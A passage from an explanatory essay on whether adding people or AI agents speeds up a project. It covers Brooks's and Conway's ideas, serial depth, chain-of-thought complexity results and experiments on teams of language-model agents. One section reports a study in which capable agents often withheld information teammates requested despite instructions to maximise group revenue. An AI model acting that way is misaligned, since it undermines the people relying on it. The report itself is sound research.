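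This reduces serial depth as well as coordination effort. If simpler interfaces cut the design stage of the 12-month job described earlier from two months to one, its longest chain falls from six months to five. But someone still has to choose the interfaces before anyone can build to them, and a poor choice restricts the work that follows. Parnas later realised that he had specified the order of the rotated lines for no good reason, which ruled out a design that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

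The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argued in *Design Rules* (2000) that modular designs also produce better results. Their main example was IBM's System/360 computers. The designers first set rules that every machine would follow, and separate teams then designed the processors, disk drives and other parts. Later teams could replace one part without changing the rest.

Suppose a company redesigns a computer, and the new version is as likely to be worse as better. If the company must accept or reject the whole redesign, a bad disk drive can cancel out a good processor. If the computer consists of independent modules, the company can keep the new modules that are better and reject the rest. In Baldwin and Clark's simplest model, the expected gain grows with the square root of the number of modules, so four modules give twice the gain of one, and 25 give five times as much. The model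 leaves out the cost of setting design rules and testing modules, and it assumes that improving one module never makes another worse. Where these assumptions are roughly right, having more people work in parallel can produce better results as well as more work.

### Conway's law

The way an organisation divides a problem also limits which solutions it can find. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. He reasoned that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed how. In one of his examples, a research company assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases, and the second in three.

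Conway's law, which Brooks named, suggests that early hiring is risky. Splitting a team into groups rules out designs that would need conversations between people who no longer talk, and managers do this before anyone understands the problem well. Large groups have to restrict communication to get anything done, so they are especially likely to get stuck with their first idea. Two people for a year cost about as much as a hundred people for a week, but Conway expected two well-chosen people to design a better system.

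The *Harvard Business Review* rejected Conway's paper because, he later recalled, its editors thought he had not proved his thesis. The evidence has improved since then. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* lists several supportive case studies, including one by Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili with Microsoft. In 2012 Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Baldwin compared programs that did similar jobs and found that those written by scattered volunteers were more modular than those written by close-knit company teams. The cause could run in either direction, since scattered volunteers may only be able to work on programs that are already modular.

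### One designer and many helpers

Brooks accepted that a good design must come from one mind or very few, and tried to organise large projects accordingly. He thought the most important quality of a system was conceptual integrity, meaning that its parts follow a single set of ideas, as if one person had designed it. In *The Mythical Man-Month* he recommended that a few architects decide everything the user sees, while many more people work out how to build it.

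Brooks adopted the surgical team, which his IBM colleague Harlan Mills had proposed, for building the software. One very good programmer, the surgeon, designs and writes the program. A copilot knows all the code, critiques the surgeon's work and can take over if needed. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. Two hundred people in such teams include only 20 surgeons, who form 190 possible pairs, compared with 19,900 among all 200 people.

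The support staff take over the surgeon's other work so that the one chain of thought goes faster, but they don't share in the thinking. Amdahl's law limits how much this can help. If a programmer spends 40% of the week on design thinking that nobody else can do, even perfect helpers can make the work at most 2.5 times as fast.

The arrangement also requires a system small enough for one person to understand. For larger systems, Brooks proposed that the architects understand the whole system in outline and leave the details to the surgeons. His main evidence was his regret about having 150 people write the OS/360 specifications, which is useful testimony but a single case.

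### How soon can an organisation get an answer?

Serial work might limit how soon an organisation reaches an answer, how long a chain of thought it can complete by a deadline, or what it can solve at all. The limit on time follows if people think at a fixed speed and the problem has many steps that must be done in order, even if no single person has to hold the whole problem in mind.

The American company Moderna came close to such a limit with its COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The final trial, with about 30,000 people, began on 27 July, and the US drug regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled. The previous record for a new vaccine was about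 four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

Moderna saved much of the time by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. It began the second phase of trials while the first was still running. It also prepared for mass production before it had the trial results, and the US government paid for doses that would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed.

More volunteers could shorten part of the final trial. The researchers had to wait until enough people had caught the virus, and twice as many volunteers produce about twice as many cases a week. But the two doses had to be 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted at least half of the volunteers to be observed for two months after the second. More volunteers could not shorten that observation, because a side effect that takes six weeks to appear takes that long in a trial of any size. If all 30,000 had received their first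 dose on 27 July, they would have had the second on 24 August and completed the two months on 24 October. Moderna applied for authorisation on 30 November, so recruiting everyone immediately could have saved about five weeks.

The chain of steps had also started long before 2020. Moderna could choose a design in two days because in 2005 scientists had published a way to stop the immune system from attacking injected RNA, and in 2017 a way to stabilise the crucial protein of a related virus. Nobody could have done that research in January 2020, whatever the budget.

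Biological processes took up much of the fixed time in this project, and faster thinkers would also have had to wait for them. Yudkowsky suggested a way to tell which fields are limited by thinking. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so those fields are probably limited by equipment. Most laboratories close overnight, so he concluded that they must be limited by their researchers' thinking. The inference is a bit loose, since a laboratory may close at night because a night shift would cost more than it was worth.

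### How deep can an organisation think before a deadline?

A fixed deadline limits the depth of a group's thinking, because a group with a year to think can complete only as many successive steps as fit into a year. That number depends on the group's serial speed, which is how fast it completes steps that must follow one another.

Besides using specialists, an organisation can raise its serial speed by working in shifts. If one person can think for eight hours a day, three people taking turns can keep a single chain of thought going around the clock. If each spends an hour catching up on the previous shift, they get 21 hours of progress a day, about 2.6 times as much as one person. If catching up takes four hours, they get 12. If it takes more than five hours and 20 minutes, one person working alone would be faster, which is roughly what went wrong in Ought's relay experiment. Even with perfect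 handovers, the gain can't exceed a factor of three, because there are only 24 hours in a day.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence has no such limit, and he considered minds that run 10,000 times faster than ours. Yudkowsky calculated that a conversation lasting 150,000 years without a break, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 performed about a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each step was far simpler than a remark.

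An organisation of people falls far behind a fast enough mind on problems that require a very long chain of steps, and hiring more people does little to close the gap. It is much less clear how often this matters, because a large group can search for a method with a shorter chain and try many approaches at once.

### Is anything out of reach altogether?

With enough time, and records that successors can understand, people can make a chain of thought as long as they like, so serial depth gives no reason to think that an organisation could never solve a problem. An argument that organisations can't solve some problems at all would have to rest on the claim that those problems need one mind to hold the whole. Bostrom thought the most likely candidates were problems with so many interdependent parts that nobody can check one part separately. Arbital similarly mentions problems that require "one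 BIG brain".

Mathematicians have finished at least one project that was too big for most of them to hold in their heads. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. About a hundred people proved it in pieces over several decades, in journal articles totalling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but it had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. The gap was probably easier to miss because no one person had checked everything, but the group still completed the proof.

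Some ideas may still be too complicated for any human mind, however well other people prepare the material. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who can't understand linear algebra could, with endless time and paper, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. But if the simulation was accurate, the correct answers would be on the paper. An organisation could also run such a simulation and produce correct answers that none of its members understood.

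A large group of people could in principle simulate a brain by hand, but it would take them far too long to be useful. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, a brain has 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections that fire around 100 times a second, which makes 10,000 trillion operations a second. One person doing one operation a second would need about 300 million years to simulate a single second of thought. Seven billion people sharing the work perfectly would need more than two weeks, and simulating an hour of von Neumann's thinking would take them over 160 years.

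Organisations also face limits because speech conveys information slowly, practical skills are hard to write down, and people tend to work less hard in groups. These limits are separate from serial depth and would matter even if every problem divided perfectly.

Organisations can get around some of these limits by building tools. Bostrom distinguished what a system can do directly from what it can do after developing the technology it needs. He argued that speed, collective and quality superintelligence could all eventually do the same things, since each could create the others. Present-day humans could eventually do those things too, if they can build any one of the three. An organisation that would take 160 years to work through a problem by hand may do better to spend the first ten years building a machine that thinks faster.

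## Can many short attempts by an AI model replace one long line of thought?

An organisation that wants more thinking done can now run copies of an AI model instead of hiring people. It can give a thousand copies the same question and take their most common answer, or let one copy work a thousand times as long. Both options take roughly the same amount of computation, but the thousand copies finish far sooner. But if the question needs a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, every copy may stop before reaching the end.

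### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most current models are transformers, which send every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer gathers information from other tokens and does arithmetic on it. The layers have to run in order, but within a layer the computer can process every token of a question at once. This makes transformers fast to train on chips that do many calculations at the same time.

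Suppose a standard transformer has 100 layers. If it has to answer immediately, it gets 100 steps in a row, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. It can get more steps only by writing something down first. It adds each token it writes to the text, then goes through all 100 layers again to produce the next. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working, called a chain of thought, before the answer, the longest sequence of dependent steps can grow to about 100,000 steps.

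To solve a time-lock puzzle, a model that writes down each remainder has to do only one squaring at a time, while a model that must answer immediately has to fit all the squarings into its layers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on repeated squaring, tracking five objects through a series of shuffles, and computing the output of a circuit of logic gates. The models needed only a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but without one they needed many layers or failed altogether.

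### What the theorems assume

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a limit on transformers that answer immediately in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). A circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute anything such a transformer can, as long as the circuit may get wider for longer inputs. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that one computer can solve in reasonable time. If they are right, no transformer that answers immediately can reliably decide whether a long enough list of if–then rules contradicts itself.

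Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They called this the parallelism trade-off, because developers rely on parallelism to train very large models. Their proof applies only to long enough inputs, so a model may still solve short cases. It also doesn't cover models that read back their own output.

A transformer can compute much more when it reads back its own output. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T tokens of working can carry out any calculation that needs T logic gates. If T can grow as a power of the input's length, this covers every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that chains add little if their length grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

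Parallel attempts can replace chains that short. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves this by writing out every possible chain and checking them all at once. For example, there are about a million possible chains of 20 symbols if each symbol is 0 or 1. Because each chain is already complete, a computer can check all its steps at the same time. Like the clerks' trick of preparing for both values of a carried digit, the method becomes hopeless when the chains are long.

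In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) turned these results into a broader claim about machine learning. Their hypothesis is that more parallel computation will not be enough for many important problems, which also need more steps in a row. They proposed that predicting the motion of many colliding particles, making a series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial. They had to assume that P and NC differ, because otherwise no problem in P would be inherently serial.

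Liu and colleagues give the example of a hard Sudoku, in which each blank depends on the others, and write that no algorithm can shortcut the process. The example is doubtful because, as the grid gets larger, the total work needed by every known method grows explosively, and they excluded such problems from the hypothesis. They also acknowledged that a problem that is serial in its worst cases can still have a parallel solution in most cases that people meet, or a parallel method that gives a good enough approximation. We can learn little about worst cases from a school maths question with six steps.

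Nobody has proved any of the assumptions in these arguments. When AI proved Valiant's conjecture about the permanent in November 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves without unproved assumptions that, for inputs of length n, chains of about n² tokens can solve some problems that chains of about n tokens cannot. The longer chain also does more total work, so the theorem doesn't show that one long chain beats many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

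It is also unclear how well such theories predict what trained models do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with experiments on transformers that answer immediately, and none explained all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Even a correct prediction could have the wrong explanation. Small transformers failed, as predicted, to learn whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, but they couldn't fit even their training examples, which suggests that training failed to find a solution, whether or not one existed.

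### One long attempt against many short ones

Liu and colleagues collected earlier experiments in which both methods used the same number of tokens. On four sets of maths problems, one longer chain of thought did better than a majority vote over several shorter ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the vote stopped improving, while longer chains kept helping until the model ran out of context. Equal numbers of tokens do not mean exactly equal computing power, though, because the model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so tokens late in a long chain require more computation.

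*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle designed to make the difference as clear as possible. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points, in random order. The points form two separate, identical networks. The model has to decide which of two destinations can be reached from a given starting point. In the main version, each network is a series of junctions. A short route and a long route lead from each junction to the next, and another route leads to a dead end. Nothing at the junction distinguishes the routes, so a model that can't look far ahead has to guess.

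In one experiment, a transformer with four layers was trained only on the shortest routes through networks, while another was trained on complete searches, including the wrong turns. On networks with five stages, the model trained on searches found a valid route every time, and the model trained on shortest routes never did.

The shortest-route model did about as well as random guessing would. Each route offers three choices at the first junction and four at each later one, so the chance of guessing a five-stage route is 1 in 3 × 4⁴, or 1 in 768. Even with a perfect checker, the model would need about 2,300 separate attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and each further stage would multiply that number by four. The searching model's chain grows only in proportion to the number of stages, because it visits each wrong turning at most once.

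Three larger models with 32 billion parameters each (Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1) showed the same pattern on a smaller network. Each needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, partly because it spent many of them describing its plan. With shorter attempts, even many extra tries barely helped.

The evidence is less clear above that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues reported that their small searching model always gained more from a longer chain than from more attempts with the same total number of tokens. But they also concluded that extra attempts become the better use of computing power once the chain is long enough. The second claim seems more plausible as a general rule, because a search that has already covered the whole network gains nothing by continuing.

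Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved that a vote over a reasonable number of very short attempts is hardly more accurate than a coin toss on puzzles of this kind. The proof assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory. Counting votes is a shallow calculation, so adding it to shallow attempts leaves the whole procedure shallow.

But workers can solve this kind of puzzle quickly in parallel if they share results. Suppose a route has 1,024 steps and a worker stands at each point along it. Each worker first learns from the next one which point lies two steps ahead. In the next round they share what they have learned, so each knows the point four steps ahead, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds, the worker at the start knows where the route ends. The short attempts in *Let Me Think!* failed because each began from nothing and passed on only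 its final answer. Agents that share a project can pass on more than that, but they have to coordinate.

### When many attempts do better

Separate attempts work best when answers are easy to check. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the chance is only 1%, 300 attempts give about 95%. The failed attempts don't matter as long as a checker rejects them all. The checker can be a set of tests for a computer program, or software such as Lean, which verified Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture.

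A majority vote needs no checker, but it works only if the correct answer is the most common one. If each copy chooses the right one of two options 45% of the time, adding more copies makes the vote less likely to be right. When there are many possible wrong answers, the vote can succeed even when copies are right much less often. For example, if only six of 30 copies get a calculation right, their answer still wins as long as no wrong number appears more than five times. In *Let Me Think!*, checking whether an attempt had found a real route worked better than a vote, because many attempts that found no route guessed a destination.

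Longer chains can also be less accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), models answered each question several times. On maths problems, the shortest chain was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the longest was right less often, by 5 to 19 points. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on some competition problems rose with the length of the chain up to a point, then fell.

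These results are compatible with the experiments in which longer chains did better. A model that makes a mistake early may write at length while trying to recover, so a long chain can be a sign of a mistake as well as a cause of one. Stopping that attempt sooner would not have made its answer right. The results do suggest a way to use parallel attempts with little computation, which is to start several and keep whichever finishes first.

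Even when a computer can check the answers, making many attempts helps only if each one has a realistic chance of success. A computer could check a formal proof about P and NP, but on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow compared using language models on that problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because too much has to happen first. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months. That could answer Fortnow's objection if the AI builds on its own results, but not if it makes the same short attempt millions of times.

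### Why thirty copies are not thirty opinions

The 96% figure for 30 attempts assumes that the attempts fail independently. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 30 misunderstand a question in the same way, they are no better than one attempt.

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. The statistician Leslie Kish published the usual correction in 1965. It gives an effective team size, the number of independent workers whose combined evidence would equal that of a team whose answers are correlated:

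effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between the answers of any two, which is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if they always match. The effective team size is the number by which averaging all N answers divides the variance due to chance. It equals N if the answers are independent and is smaller if they are correlated.

For 30 copies with a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective team size is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 1.9. Adding more copies can never raise this above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

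| Copies | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A vote with an effective team size of two can be more accurate than a vote between two independent voters. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple model of shared mistakes in which all the copies succeed or fail together on a share ρ of questions and are independent on the rest. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and each copy picks the right one of two options 60% of the time. A very large vote gets nearly all the questions the copies answer independently right, but only 60% of the others, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. About 17 fully independent voters would do equally well. The formula correctly predicts that extra copies soon stop helping, but it can underestimate the accuracy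 they reach.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured effective team size for up to 30 copies of a model. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated some on other models. The copies answered 724 difficult multiple-choice questions from the general test MMLU, 198 from GPQA Diamond, and 1,017 word problems with awkward numbers from GSM-Hard. Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing either everyone else's answers (a debate), only its own, or irrelevant answers to other questions.

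On the word problems, debate raised agreement among the copies from 0.51 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means that every copy gives the same answer. Thirty debating copies had an effective team size of about 1.8, while 30 copies that saw only their own answers or irrelevant ones reached about 6. On the two multiple-choice sets, debating teams could not get much above an effective size of 1.2, however many copies they had. Agreement on those sets was slightly higher before the debate than after it, so the debate did not cause the low effective size.

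Surprisingly, the loss of variety reduced accuracy only slightly. On the word problems, a single answer was right about 10% of the time. A team that debated reached about 26%, and a team whose members only reconsidered their own answers reached about 28%. Bertalanič and Fortuna concluded that the gain came from reconsidering, and that the other copies' answers added nothing. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective team member.

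Discussion can also make answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model discuss questions over three rounds. Teams of the smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did not reliably beat a single copy. Larger models often improved as copies were added, then got worse. In one test on abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so four and eight copies differ by only four answers out of 51, too few to be sure exactly where the peak is. Still, large groups generally reduced performance most on reasoning tasks.

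Of the remedies Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different families worked. Combining Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in equal numbers raised the highest possible effective team size from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the MMLU questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. By their own measurements a ceiling remained, although their abstract describes the mix as escaping it. Thirty agents from the three families still supplied less variety than three independent agents would.

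It is hard to say how far these results apply to the strongest models of late 2026, because Bertalanič and Fortuna didn't test teams of them. The only commercial model they tested as a team was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light version of Google's Gemini. In their data, copies of stronger models tended to agree more. Copies of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with each other more than copies of the 7B version did on all three sets of questions, and copies of Qwen3-8B that wrote out their reasoning had an effective team size of 1.02 after debating the MMLU questions.

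The copies of Qwen3-8B often agreed because they were right, since the model answered 87% of those questions correctly on its own. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that the copies tended to be right or wrong on the same questions, but people would too, since some questions are hard for everyone. Each question in all three sets also has one short correct answer. Copies working on an open-ended problem have more ways to differ, and whoever runs them can tell each to try a different approach.

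Testing small teams is a fairly inexpensive way to estimate how much additional copies of a frontier model add on a particular task. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of two, three and five copies to predict the effective size of teams of up to 30, and for the three open model families their predictions were off by 5% to 12% on average.

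## What happens when more AI agents are put on one project?

AI agents are models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Unlike separate attempts at a question, several agents working on one program can build on each other's work, each writing a different part and using what the others have finished. But they also have to coordinate and wait for each other, as Brooks's programmers did.

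Agents are much easier to experiment on than programmers. A researcher can give the same project to one agent and then to five, with none of them remembering the earlier attempt, which no company can do with people. The main experiments so far compare teams whose size stays the same throughout, so they can show whether larger teams work faster or do better work, but not what happens when new agents join a project that is already late.

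### Twenty subtasks for up to five agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues, who compared agent teams with Amdahl's law, gave teams of one to five agents three small programming projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data, and a program that draws vector graphics. Each project had twenty subtasks, each of which was to write one function in its own file. They made three versions of each project that differed in how many subtasks had to wait for others. All the agents in a team used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

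| Version of the project | Subtasks in one chain | Independent subtasks | Highest speed-up for five agents, by Amdahl's law | Highest speed-up for five agents, by serial depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Amdahl's law slightly underestimates the possible speedup here, because the other agents could do the independent subtasks while one works through the chain. The last column allows for this overlap and assumes that all subtasks take equally long.

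In one experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand and gave the whole chain to one agent. Teams gained most on the highly parallel projects, where the typical speed-up across team sizes was about 2.2, and very little on the highly serial ones. On the highly parallel projects, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini agents fell clearly short of Amdahl's limit, while the shortfall for Claude teams was small enough to be due to chance.

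In another experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks, and the median speed-up over all projects fell from 1.36 to 0.88. The typical team therefore took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that others had finished, or started on functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one run, all three Gemini agents claimed the first subtask in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. Teams that organised themselves had a median of 19 failed tests while working, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks.

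Agents with nothing to do kept using tokens. In one two-agent run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of these were congratulations to the other agent for finishing a subtask. Even with assigned subtasks, teams on highly serial projects used on average nearly six times as many tokens as a single agent, for a speed-up of 1.13.

Letting agents choose their own work did have one advantage. When one agent was slow, the others could take over unfinished subtasks. With fixed assignments, the slowest agent in each round typically finished 2.6 seconds after the average one, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents chose for themselves.

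In the experiment, some subtasks had to wait for others partly because the researchers required it. They specified every function in full, so a programmer could have written code that called a function before it existed. But the software did not let agents claim a subtask until the subtasks it depended on were complete. In one run, a Claude agent reported for 13 rounds that it was still blocked, although the team already had working code for eleven later subtasks. The experiment measures how much time a team gains when some steps have to wait, but not how often they have to wait in real programming projects.

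The agents also decided when a subtask was complete, and the software did not check that the subtask's tests passed. Only the self-organised teams ran out of time. The researchers reran those attempts, 91 times in all, and left out the ones that still failed, which probably makes the self-organised teams look better than they were.

### The same computation for one agent or several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a team of agents does better than a single agent when both get the same total computation. They tried 260 combinations of model, type of task and form of organisation, using nine models up to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some teams, a coordinator gave out the work and combined the results. In others, the agents debated as equals, or had a coordinator but could also talk to each other. In the simplest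 arrangement, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.

The table gives a single agent's average score and the relative change with the best and worst forms of team. For example, 80.8% in the first row means that the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Type of task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
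| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent can read a company's official filings while another looks for news and a third studies its operations. The coordinator then combines what they found. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often ran out of budget before it had covered enough.

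The Minecraft tasks were often very short. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the available blocks and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, since a lookup takes no time and every agent could already see the blocks. The steps did have to be done in order, but much of the loss came from dividing tasks that involved very little work. The 70% loss was in the teams whose outputs a program simply joined together.

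Giving a team the same total computation as a single agent tests efficiency, not speed. If one agent can use 4,800 tokens and each agent in a team of four can use 1,200, equal scores count as a tie, even though the team may have finished in a quarter of the time. A manager who adds agents to a project also normally pays for more computation rather than dividing the existing budget. The losses in the table therefore don't show that extra agents with their own budgets would do harm.

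It isn't entirely clear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues gave all the systems the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but they wrote that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If the second description is closer to what happened, the losing teams lost despite using more tokens.

Kim and colleagues concluded that each agent's share of a fixed budget becomes too small beyond three or four agents. This constraint should matter much less when the budget grows with the team. Even with a fixed budget, three or four agents was not a firm limit, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven in a smaller test of up to nine.

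They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. This pattern held up better than their other results under stricter statistical tests. Part of the pattern is probably arithmetic, because a score of 60% can't rise by 80%. On software faults, each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems, so a single score could easily be off by 20 percentage points. If the pattern holds, better models will need teams less often for the same tasks, but people will also give those models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again score below 45%.

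### A hundred agents with a share of the data each

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams on problems in which no agent has all the data. For example, each agent receives an equal share of a list of numbers and must exchange messages with the others until it can give the answer for the whole list. An ordinary computer program could solve these problems almost instantly, so the test measures coordination, not useful work. It covered 30 kinds of problem, teams of 2 to 100 agents, and three open models.

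The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 61.2% of the time in teams of two and 18.1% in teams of 100. The drop may not be due to team size alone, because the problems also grew. Each agent received about the same amount of data whatever the team size, so a team of 100 had about 50 times as much data as a team of two. To separate the two effects, the researchers also gave a single agent all the data at once. The next table shows results for another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, and the hardest, such as sorting the whole list.

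| Agents in the team | Easiest problems: one agent with all the data | Easiest problems: team | Hardest problems: one agent with all the data | Hardest problems: team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

One agent with all the data did better than the team in every row, but its score also fell steeply as the data grew. On the easiest problems, the team of two scored 85% as high as the single agent, and the team of 100 scored half as high. Having to coordinate did lower the teams' scores, but by far less than the fall from 82% to 10% suggests.

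The agents usually worked out a sensible way to communicate. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, as a good programmer would have arranged. They failed more often at deciding when they had enough information and at combining the results. One agent gave its answer after hearing from only 28 of the 100 agents. In another run, 100 agents calculating a checksum gave 12 different answers, although 86 agreed. The scoring was also strict, because it required every agent to give the right answer, while a real project usually needs only one correct copy.

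On the hardest problems, teams did worse when one agent took the lead, because that agent then received everyone's data and couldn't handle it all. Brooks's surgical team has the same weakness if the work is too large for the surgeon to understand.

Agents can also fail to help each other when nothing about the task prevents it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request or send information without penalty, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asked and always answered completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, teams of OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50%, and teams of the more capable o3 completed only 17%.

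To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of each exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When software made every request and the agents only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. The agents often didn't send what others had asked for, even though withholding it gained them nothing. A small bonus for sharing helped with this, and more explicit instructions helped models that had trouble carrying out the tasks. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date, but they show that a team can lose most of its output because of how a model behaves, even on work that divides easily.

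### Is there a best number of agents?

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) reported in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that the best team size for building web applications is about eight agents. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents, running a version of the Kimi K2 model, build eight applications, including a shop and a library catalogue. The average number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose.

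Eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent on average, but total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent was the cheapest. Wu and colleagues called eight the optimum, although they acknowledged that tokens per agent measure neither quality nor time. The result therefore doesn't show that eight agents build an application best or fastest.

An invented example shows how such an optimum can arise. Suppose every project uses a fixed 640,000 tokens, plus 20,000 per agent, plus 10,000 times the square of the number of agents for coordination.

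| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 670,000 | 670,000 |
| 4 | 880,000 | 220,000 |
| 8 | 1,440,000 | 180,000 |
| 16 | 3,520,000 | 220,000 |

The average number of tokens per agent is lowest at eight agents, because the fixed token use is divided among eight and coordination does not yet use very many tokens. But eight agents together use more than twice as many tokens as one. The average would have the same minimum even if the seven extra agents contributed nothing to the application.

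Wu and colleagues then tested an arrangement based on Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator gives work to specialists and limits how much they talk to each other. On five applications, it completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, which they used as a single-agent baseline. It took 214.5 seconds on average, compared with 159.7 for Claude Code. Most of the extra time came from one application that took twice as long, and on the other four the surgical team was about 6% slower. Five applications are too few to tell whether the team completed more functions by luck, but there is no sign that it saved time.

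### Sixteen agents write a compiler

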